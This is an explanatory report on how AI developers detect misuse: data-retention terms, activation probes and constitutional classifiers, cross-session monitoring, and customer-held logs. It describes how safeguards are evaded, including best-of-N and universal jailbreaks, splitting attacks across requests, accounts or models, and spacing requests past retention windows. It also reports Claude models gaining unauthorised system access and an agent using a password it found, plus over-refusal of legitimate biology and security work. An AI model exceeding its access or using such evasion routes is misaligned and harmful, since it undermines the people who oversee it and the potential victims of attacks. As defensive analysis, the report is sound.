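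Terms can also differ within one channel. Fable 5.2 isn't available under Anthropic's ordinary ZDR terms unless Anthropic makes an exception. But a customer can turn on 30-day retention in one workspace to use Fable 5.2, and keep ZDR in the others for older models. OpenAI lets customers choose retention terms for each project, while SpaceXSI applies ZDR to a whole team.

Under the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock with zero data retention, but AWS promises this only until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days, and it plans to let customers hold the data in their own storage.

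The inventory is more useful if each row also includes the channel's share of traffic. The invented developer handles 100 million requests a day, and customers who demand ZDR bring in 30% of its revenue. Suppose they also send 30% of its requests, and another 25% come through cloud companies that keep the records themselves. The developer then has searchable records for the remaining 45 million requests a day. If it keeps them for 30 days, it has records of 1.35 billion requests. It could truthfully announce that it keeps 30 days of records even though it has none for 55% of its traffic.

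### Common mistakes

A company can promise not to train on customers' data and still keep it, though people often assume the promise rules that out. SpaceXSI promises not to train on API requests without permission, but it stores them for 30 days, so a safety team can still search them.

A developer does not necessarily see everything its cloud partner sees. If someone misuses an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft employees may read the flagged prompts, so an investigator would need to request the records from Microsoft rather than only from OpenAI.

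OpenAI and Microsoft both offer "Modified Abuse Monitoring", but on different terms. OpenAI excludes customers' content from its abuse logs, while Microsoft removes human review and warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately.

Zero data retention (ZDR) rarely covers every feature. If a customer lets Google's Gemini models use Google Search, Google stores the prompts and output for 30 days, and the customer can't turn this off. Anthropic generally won't stop a customer with ZDR from using a feature that stores data, such as file uploads, so one engineer can create records that the customer's lawyers think don't exist. SpaceXSI blocks new file uploads for customers with ZDR.

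Finally, people rely on old copies of the terms or on the names of settings. A bank that finds "provider_data_share" switched on in its Bedrock account today may conclude that Anthropic is receiving its prompts. That conclusion was reasonable in June but is wrong now. AWS published the old and new rules under the same title, so whoever fills in the inventory should save a dated copy of every page they rely on.

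## Checking each request as it arrives

The hypothetical developer has no searchable records for 55% of its traffic, but it can still check those requests while the model processes them. Even under zero data retention (ZDR), a prompt stays in memory until the model finishes its response, which is long enough for an automated check. The checks also work through a cloud reseller that agrees to run them, as AWS does for Fable on Bedrock. On a customer's own system or with a downloaded model, they work only if whoever runs the model leaves them on.

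### One request, step by step

Suppose a hospital engineer asks a model to find and fix a weakness in the hospital's appointment system. The model's developer wants it to help with this but not with breaking into the same system, and the two requests can look alike.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through many layers of calculation. Each layer produces numbers called activations, which the model needs anyway to write its response. A probe is a small classifier that reuses these numbers. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

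p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The input to σ is called a logit.

If the probability is low, the model starts to respond. The probe produces a new score with each token, and the system averages recent scores so that one odd word doesn't stop a harmless answer. If the average crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier that uses more compute, usually a language model fine-tuned for the job.

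*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that combines the two logits as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. If the engineer's request gets 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier, the total is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a cut-off of zero, the response continues, because the second check has corrected a false alarm from the first.

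If the total is above the cut-off, the system can end the response or hand the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with Fable. According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI's system may pause the response in higher-risk cases while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation, and it withholds disallowed text from the user. This review makes the user wait longer but doesn't require anyone to store anything.

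Any company that handles the text, including one that builds an app on someone else's model, can run a separate classifier. Only the company running the model can use a probe, because a probe needs the model's activations. That company also needs a new probe for each model, because activations differ between models.

### What refusal training catches

The model itself may also decline a request because of its refusal training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports tests of the model without classifiers. Through the API, with no added instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. In Anthropic's own app, which adds standing instructions called a system prompt, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of benign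 ones.

Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail. Even so, the failure rate was about 11 times higher through the API than in the app. In longer simulated conversations about child safety, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of cases through the API and 100% in the app. API customers write their own system prompts, so a developer shouldn't use results from its app to describe how the model behaves for these customers.

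### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 and 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what a model may help with. The rules allowed explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote examples of allowed and forbidden conversations, and the researchers used them to train one classifier for requests and another for responses.

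Their best-known results come from two different versions. To test the first, they offered 405 people up to $15,000 to extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this version refused far more requests than later versions did.

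The researchers tested the second, more practical version automatically, on attacks they had kept out of its training, so the 3,000 hours of human testing are little evidence of how well it would hold up against people. With the classifiers, the model refused over 95% of the attacks in the automatic test, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic also reports that participants in a bug bounty programme, which pays people to find flaws, found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a field.

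The 2025 classifiers scored requests and responses separately, so they missed some exchanges in which the request and response were harmful only when read together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with one classifier that scores the response alongside the request. This took more compute, so they added a classifier that needed less compute to screen exchanges first, and finally replaced that screening classifier with a probe.

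| Design | Computing cost, relative to the 2025 design | Serious breaks found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers (2025 design) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a costlier one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a costlier classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

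A serious break here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The system needed much less compute because the probe sent only about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier and used very little compute itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

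The evidence on security is weaker because testers found so few breaks. At the third design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 breaks, so finding one doesn't show that the probe made the system safer. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the third, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic says the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05% with the final design. But in the researchers' own comparison, the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final design also refused slightly more often than the two before it, in exchange for a much lower running cost.

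### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tried using probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is a harder problem because such requests closely resemble those from people defending against attacks, and both resemble ordinary programming. The researchers checked only requests, not responses, and compared their probes with language models instructed to act as classifiers.

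| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | Chosen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security requests wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Disguised attack requests missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. A combination that used Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe was unsure made slightly fewer errors overall than Flash alone, although the margins of error overlapped. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone.

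Probes can fail badly on material unlike their training data. A simple probe trained on short requests missed 99% of attacks placed inside very long ones, such as those that include whole codebases. The researchers changed the probe's design because training on long requests would have cost 22 times as much, and the new probe missed only 3% of these attacks.

When setting the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false flag on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That makes sense for a product where almost every request is harmless. Google has since put probes into Gemini, but the researchers warn that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

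### Tests of a model on sale

Anthropic uses the two-stage design to block cyber misuse of Fable 5.1. The probe sends anything related to cybersecurity to a second classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. The Anthropic system card reports that these classifiers caught essentially every harmful example in the company's coverage test. A test that a classifier passes completely can't show where it fails, so the attempts by outside testers are more informative.

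The security firm 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Another firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two of the borderline ones. Anthropic chose what to publish about these tests, but it did publish the partial successes of a third firm, Trajectory Labs.

### What the checks cost

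The hypothetical developer spends $4 billion a year on inference. A 24% overhead, roughly that of the 2025 classifiers, would add $960 million to that bill, as much as the developer would lose if 16% of its customers left. The newer classifiers, at a 1% overhead, would add $40 million, which is less than it would lose if 1% of its customers left.

Anthropic calculated the 1% figure for Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. The same second classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a small model, which might tempt a developer to protect its cheapest products less.

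Testing adds a cost that doesn't grow with traffic. Before previewing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is more than $1.4 million, which a large developer can easily afford but a small one may find harder to.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

False alarms are now a bigger obstacle than computing cost. Suppose one in a million of the developer's 100 million daily requests is serious misuse. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce the following results each day.

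| | Requests | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Everything else | 99,999,900 | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million |

Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of requests. Halving the false alarm rate to 0.05% still leaves more than 500 false flags for each correct one. For half the flags to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about one in a million harmless requests.

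The developer could block everything the classifier flags, but that would refuse about 100,000 legitimate requests a day to stop 95 harmful ones. It could instead have people review the flagged requests. At five minutes each, the reviews would take more than 8,300 hours a day, which would require over 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. At an assumed $50 an hour, the reviews would cost about $152 million a year.

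Strict ZDR rules out the second option because reviewers need the text after the request has ended. The developer could negotiate an exception for flagged sessions, like the one in Anthropic's terms. But if ZDR customers send 30% of the traffic, the developer would then keep about 30,000 harmless requests a day from customers who insisted that it keep none.

A second automated check helps. If it cleared 99% of the false flags and kept 95% of the correct ones, about 1,000 false flags and 90 correct ones would remain each day. This assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier shared fewer errors than two separate classifiers did, which is a good reason to pair a probe with a classifier. But about 1,000 harmless requests a day would still need a final decision, and under strict ZDR a machine would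 have to make it.

### Who gets refused

False refusals mainly affect people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged harmless security requests about 47 times as often as ordinary coding requests. Security firms therefore face a high rate of false refusals even when the overall average is low, and a hospital or drug company can have the same problem with questions about biology.

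Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards it acknowledged were "stricter than would be ideal". It reported that more than 95% of sessions never triggered a switch to the weaker model, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But at launch the safeguards blocked almost all biology questions. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that standard cancer terminology was enough to trigger them, according to Il Software's *Claude Fable 5* (2026).

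Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad block on the grounds that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It illustrates why the line is hard to draw with the blood pressure drug captopril, since scientists had to isolate toxic parts of snake venom to develop it. Mowshowitz also defends the block in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that Anthropic was never going to offer everyone the unrestricted model, so users should compare a 5% chance of getting the older model with getting it every time. The comparison works for most people, but a biologist who got the older model for nearly every question gained very little.

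Some refusals that customers resent are deliberate. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic blocks this work on Fable because the text of a request alone doesn't show whether the owner agreed. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Security professionals can apply for relaxed checks, but they must first prove who they are through a verification scheme.

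Switching a request to a weaker model is less disruptive than refusing it, but it can lower the quality of unrelated work. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, although the two have identical weights. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the gap to cyber safeguards triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers knew about those safeguards, but Fable 5 originally also had a hidden one that gave worse answers to some requests about building advanced AI. Anthropic made it visible after protests.

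### Pressure to block less

Anthropic has loosened Fable's checks several times since June. In August it retrained the biology classifier and cut switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, made about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Together, these cuts would leave about nine biology blocks for every 100 at launch. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% in the same release, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

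Better classifiers and looser rules each explain part of the drop in false positives. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the fall to a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic now allows some requests that it used to block on purpose. Anyone comparing block rates between versions should therefore check whether the rules also changed.

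Competitors' releases affect those rules. In July, Anthropic said it aimed to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not. A request that Fable blocks therefore becomes acceptable when a rival releases a stronger model. This makes sense for one company, because refusing help that attackers can easily get elsewhere mainly hurts defenders. But if every developer follows the same rule, the least cautious one effectively sets the limit for all of them.

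Commercial pressure also mostly favors blocking less, because customers whose work the classifier blocks can complain or leave, while the people an attack would harm usually have no dealings with the developer. Still, competition hasn't removed every check that could drive customers away. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for cybersecurity than it used for its less capable Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research.

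### What a single check misses

A check on a single exchange can't establish who is asking, whether they have permission, or what they will do with the answer. It also can't count earlier attempts. If a classifier catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that blocks one version of a request will often block the next. Still, a developer that can't link the attempts to each other can't stop the person after the tenth.

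Checking requests individually can also miss an aim that is spread across several of them, as Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1 showed. In about 74 hours, its testers never got a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) from Fable alone. But in ten sessions described in Anthropic's system card, they got partial help through requests that Anthropic's policy allowed individually. In four of these, they ended up with a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Fable's safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall aim. To recognise that aim in the other requests, Anthropic would have had to link them over time, including any that went to another company's model.

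## Finding misuse spread over many requests and accounts

Cross-session monitoring links requests over time and across accounts to find patterns that no single request shows. It might have connected the harmless-looking requests that Trajectory Labs' testers made to Fable 5.1. Unlike a real-time classifier, it needs stored records, which zero data retention (ZDR) agreements prevent.

### Patterns that a single request hides

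Repeated probing is the simplest pattern. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. A classifier scores each version separately, but anyone who can count the versions will notice the attacker long before the hundredth attempt.

An intrusion into a company's network can take weeks, and many of its steps resemble a system administrator's work, such as listing machines or compressing files. Attackers can also divide the work between accounts. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes a campaign called ScopeCreep, in which Russian-speaking hackers used one-off ChatGPT sessions, opened with temporary email addresses, to make small improvements to their malware.

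Other attackers use someone else's account. They may do this with a stolen API key, the secret code that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who used stolen keys and mixed requests in with those of the rightful owners. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used another stolen key for about three weeks. A developer can notice that a shop's customer-service account is now being used to scan other companies' networks only if the developer has a record of how the account is normally used.

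An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can cause harm that no user intended. It may look for a missing password, find one in an old file and log in to a server that nobody mentioned. Each command looks ordinary on its own. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions three incidents, first reported in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

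### From stored records to a ban

The work has six steps: store, link, summarise, score, review and act.

Storing the hypothetical developer's 1.35 billion searchable requests would cost only about $3,400 a month, assuming each takes up 100 kilobytes (135 terabytes in total) and storage costs $25 per terabyte per month.

Investigators link records by looking for accounts that share a payment card, an internet address, a phone number or an odd way of phrasing prompts. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites, with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, to a single account and a French advertising agency. The sites looked independent but used the same hosting. Linking also produces mistakes, because thousands of students may share a university's internet address, and a careful attacker uses a new address for every account.

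Nobody can read 1.35 billion requests, so a language model summarizes each account's activity. If summarizing costs 1% as much as the original inference, the developer pays $18 million a year to cover the 45% of its traffic that it can search.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) show in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* how Anthropic turns summaries into scores. They summarised 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Each account then got a score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and the interface could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm.

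Counting an account's methods alone would have missed the worst case. The group behind a state-sponsored campaign in September 2025 scored 100 but used 30 methods, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude chain the steps of an attack with little supervision. But Guru and colleagues scored only accounts that Anthropic had already banned, so their results don't show how well the score would separate attackers from the far larger number of ordinary users.

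A person then reviews the highest scores, and the developer can ban the accounts, warn victims, inform the authorities and train new classifiers. Investigations can also start with leads from partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Without stored records, Anthropic would have had little to check the tip against.

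### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is 1.2 times as likely as an ordinary user to send each of a series of requests. One such request tells an investigator almost nothing. But if the requests are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 1.2:

odds after n requests ≈ 1.2ⁿ / 1,000,000

The odds are even when 1.2ⁿ reaches a million. That takes ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.2) = 13.82 / 0.182, or about 76 requests. Another 25 requests raise the odds to about 99 to 1.

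| What the investigator can link | Requests | Chance that an attacker sent them |
|---|---|---|
| A single request | 1 | About 1 in 830,000 |
| One of four accounts that split the work equally | 19 | About 1 in 31,000 |
| Half the requests, after deletion of the rest | 38 | About 1 in 980 |
| All the requests | 76 | About 1 in 2 |
| All the requests and 25 more | 101 | About 99 in 100 |

Losing half the records therefore cuts the odds about a thousandfold. Failing to link four accounts cuts them even more, although the developer still has every request on file.

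In practice, requests come in related groups, because someone who asks for help with a network scanner will probably ask several follow-up questions, whatever the purpose. If four related requests provide only as much evidence as one independent request, 76 of them count as 19. The developer also has to estimate the ratio from attackers it has already caught, and if the true ratio is 1.1, it needs 145 requests instead of 76. An attacker can also add innocent requests to bring the odds back down.

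The comparison with an "ordinary user" causes a harder problem, because penetration testers send much the same requests as attackers. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a tester and one in a million to an attacker, there are 100 testers for every attacker. The developer cannot tell them apart by collecting more requests of this kind, so it has to find out who the users are.

A developer needs fewer records to find misuse when each signal is stronger. The classifier in the earlier example caught 95% of misuse and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everything else, so each flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 950. Two independent flags on one account would raise those odds from one in a million to nearly even (about 0.9 to 1). A developer that keeps only flags for its ZDR customers, as Anthropic has done, can therefore still catch some repeat offenders, but it can't add up weak evidence from requests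 that never triggered a flag.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, the day it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring prompts and outputs for its Covered Models to be kept for 30 days on every platform. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reported that the rule overrode existing zero-data-retention agreements for that traffic and that customers could not opt out. Nothing changed for consumer accounts because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

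Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two reasons for retaining data. Classifiers can detect Best-of-N attacks, state espionage and data extortion only by examining many requests together, and the company wanted to be cautious with models this capable. Forrester adds another stated purpose, reducing false alarms. A team that can reread a blocked request can work out whether the block was a mistake.

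By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Forrester reports that Anthropic also promised not to train models on the data. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and get records of who has had access, which gives them some way to check these promises.

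The system deletes the data after 30 days, unless it has flagged the material or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes 30 days as a minimum, so deletion at that point is not guaranteed.

A 30-day retention period is also too short to catch some patient attackers. Someone who sends one telling request a day for 76 days never has more than about 30 stored at once, which gives odds of roughly 1 in 4,200. To do better, the developer would have to keep summaries or scores after deleting the text.

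### Who can put the records together

The rule covers every platform, but AWS holds the records from Bedrock, and records from the Google-managed version of Claude stay in Google Cloud. AWS stores each record in the region that processed the request, so even one customer's records may be in several regions.

If an attacker sends 38 requests through Anthropic's API and 38 through AWS's Bedrock, each company's evidence puts the odds that the customer is an attacker at about 1 in 980. If they combined their evidence, the odds would be even. Anthropic and AWS could exchange summaries or details of suspicious accounts, but one of them must already suspect an account before asking about it. AWS has one advantage, which is that it may know what else the customer runs on its cloud.

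Attackers also use several developers' models. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that a group with links to China used a switching tool to send work to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian propaganda operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

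Some attackers keep their prompts out of developers' records. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google observed suspected activity by another group, allegedly linked to China, that ran open-weight models on hijacked cloud computers. Neither the models' developers nor any API provider would have had the group's prompts.

### What monitoring has found

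In the best-known case, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations worldwide in September 2025. NDTV Profit, citing Anthropic's share filing, reports that a limited number of the intrusions succeeded. Guru and colleagues describe Claude scanning networks, stealing credentials and moving between machines, while people set the strategy and directed the final removal of data.

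Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of the larger cyber cases had these results:

| Who | Targets | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations | Stole email from at least eight |
| Chinese-speaking group in Hunan | About 50 organisations | Broke into an education technology company and a retailer, among others |
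| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations | Got inside at least 14 |
| Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in four days | Stole API keys from an AI vendor but never reached the unreleased Claude model they wanted |

In all four cases, attackers did real damage before Anthropic stopped them. Cross-session monitoring is slow because evidence has to build up, and attacks are getting faster. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A developer that reviews patterns once a day would usually find such an attack only after it had succeeded.

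OpenAI publishes similar cases, mostly about propaganda. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts, probably Chinese, that campaigned against new data centres in the United States. In August the company banned Russian accounts that were promoting a self-described expert community in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned two more clusters in October, one Russian and one Iranian, and that the Iranian operation had placed almost 100 articles under false names.

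OpenAI seems to have caught some of these people because they used ChatGPT for office work. The Russians in the October case mainly used it to write reports to a superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them use it to produce propaganda. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes someone with ties to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to polish progress reports. The reports referred to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local computers. If that person had also used a local model for the reports, OpenAI might not have known about the operation.

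Google's reports draw on use of its own models and on other evidence, including break-ins that its security firm Mandiant investigated. In September, Google described a criminal who harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours, and a server that managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, some of them API keys for AI services. These numbers show how much attackers use AI, but not how well Google monitors Gemini. Google did disable the accounts and other assets of a Chinese-linked group that was trying to build an automated attack tool with Gemini.

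At that point, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a tool that finds and exploits software flaws without human involvement, and links the tool to activity against French websites.

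All three companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't check most of the details. More importantly, nobody knows how many operations the companies missed. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year they studied. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Similarly, a developer that stopped looking for misuse would report less of it, even if the actual amount stayed the same.

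The published cases also provide little evidence about the 30-day rule itself. All the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved older models that the rule doesn't cover, except for one case of distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Fable's stricter classifiers may have kept attackers away. But Fable 5 was on sale for only about two months of the period the report covers, and attackers who were doing well with an older model had little reason to switch.

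### Summaries that protect privacy

A developer can look for patterns without staff reading individual conversations. Clio, a tool Anthropic described in December 2024, uses a language model to extract the topic of each conversation, groups similar conversations, and writes a description of each group that leaves out private details. It discards groups with too few users, and analysts normally see only the remaining groups.

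Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but the accounts together did, and Anthropic removed them.

This approach suits widespread misuse better than rare misuse. The minimum group size that protects an individual's privacy also hides a lone attacker with an unusual method. To ban anyone, investigators have to trace a group back to its accounts, which removes some of the privacy protection. Clio also needs conversations to analyse, and Anthropic excluded those of customers with zero-retention agreements. Summaries reduce how much of the original text people read, but a computer must still process that text before the developer deletes it.

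### A new store of sensitive data

Critics object that retaining prompts creates a new store of data that could be stolen, subpoenaed or misused. Theft is a real danger. SiliconANGLE reports that in one quarter Mandiant handled several extortion cases in which attackers took prompts, along with source code and AI models, from technology, healthcare and media companies. An AI developer's store would be a much more valuable target because it holds prompts from thousands of businesses.

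The legal risk is harder for a developer to control. Chris Farris of Securosis, quoted by InfoQ, worried that the CLOUD Act would expose European customers' prompts, because it lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. Courts can also extend a short retention period. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with ZDR, because it had no records of theirs to preserve. Anthropic publishes reports on government requests for data, but customers see these only after the requests have been made.

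Forrester also noted that Anthropic's 30-day period matched the one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and concluded that safety monitoring and government visibility were now closely linked. The match is poor evidence for this, because the order applies to access to models before release, not to customers' prompts.

Anthropic can reply that its short retention period limits what a thief could take, that its access log discourages curious staff, and that keeping records also helps customers. A company may first learn that its API key has been stolen from the AI developer, which may not notice the theft without records. This last argument is good when the customer is a software firm that leaves keys in public code, but weaker when it is a law firm with tight security. A leak would harm the law firm, while most of the benefit of keeping records would go to strangers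 whom an attacker might otherwise have harmed.

Many banks and hospitals accepted that argument but couldn't use a model on those terms, because their own rules restrict who may hold or read their data. Anthropic has since begun moving the records into storage that these customers control.

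## Monitoring when the customer keeps the data

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic predicted that its 30-day rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and would put the company's success at risk, "especially if competitors do not follow". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quoted this warning on 19 August, the day OpenAI announced that it would not follow Anthropic's approach.

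### The dispute over retention

Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers complained on social media soon after Anthropic announced the rule in June. Banks and other regulated firms had a more practical objection. Anthropic explains that before they could let it store prompts, they had to tell their own customers about the new data vendor, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Anthropic did not extend the rule to its latest Opus model. These firms could therefore stay with Anthropic if they accepted a less capable model.

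In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most advanced models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the Wall Street Journal saw this as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, and that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some attacks are visible only across several conversations, but denied that its staff needed to be able to read those conversations.

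On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the records into the customer's own cloud storage. OpenAI's offer may have sped up the announcement, but Anthropic was already working on the design. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that eight members of a group representing large US banks had spent months working on it with Anthropic. In all, more than 100 customers contributed, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. These large buyers chose to take part, so their approval is weak evidence of what smaller customers want.

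Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta on 23 November, four days after its shares began trading. The hypothetical developer's figures show why a company would build such a system. If a retention rule drove away a third of its ZDR customers, the developer would lose $600 million a year, so a design that kept them would pay for itself even if it cost tens of millions to build.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

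Suppose a bank's programming agent sends requests to Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's API. Classifiers still check each request in real time. Anthropic's systems then write an encrypted record to the bank's storage at Amazon or Google and delete their temporary copy. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which describes Anthropic's documentation, a record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning. The bank must keep these records for 30 days. It also sets the access rules, controls the encryption keys and logs who uses them.

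Controlling the keys gives the bank limited protection. In a related Anthropic service, the key stays in the customer's cloud account, and Anthropic says the cloud company logs every operation Anthropic performs with it. A customer with this control can see when someone uses the key and can cut off access. But monitoring software has to decrypt the text to scan it, and the key log doesn't show what the software does with the text after that.

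The software scans a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberweapons or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most capable models, told Metz that it makes occasional 15-minute scans. As of September, Anthropic had not said how much history the window covers. Help Net Security pointed out that this affects how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to avoid detection.

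The sales channel determines who runs the scan. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs it and the data stays in that company's environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). On Anthropic's own platform, Anthropic appears to run it. Wells Fargo, one of the banks consulted, described an arrangement in which the bank keeps custody of the data and Anthropic runs the detection.

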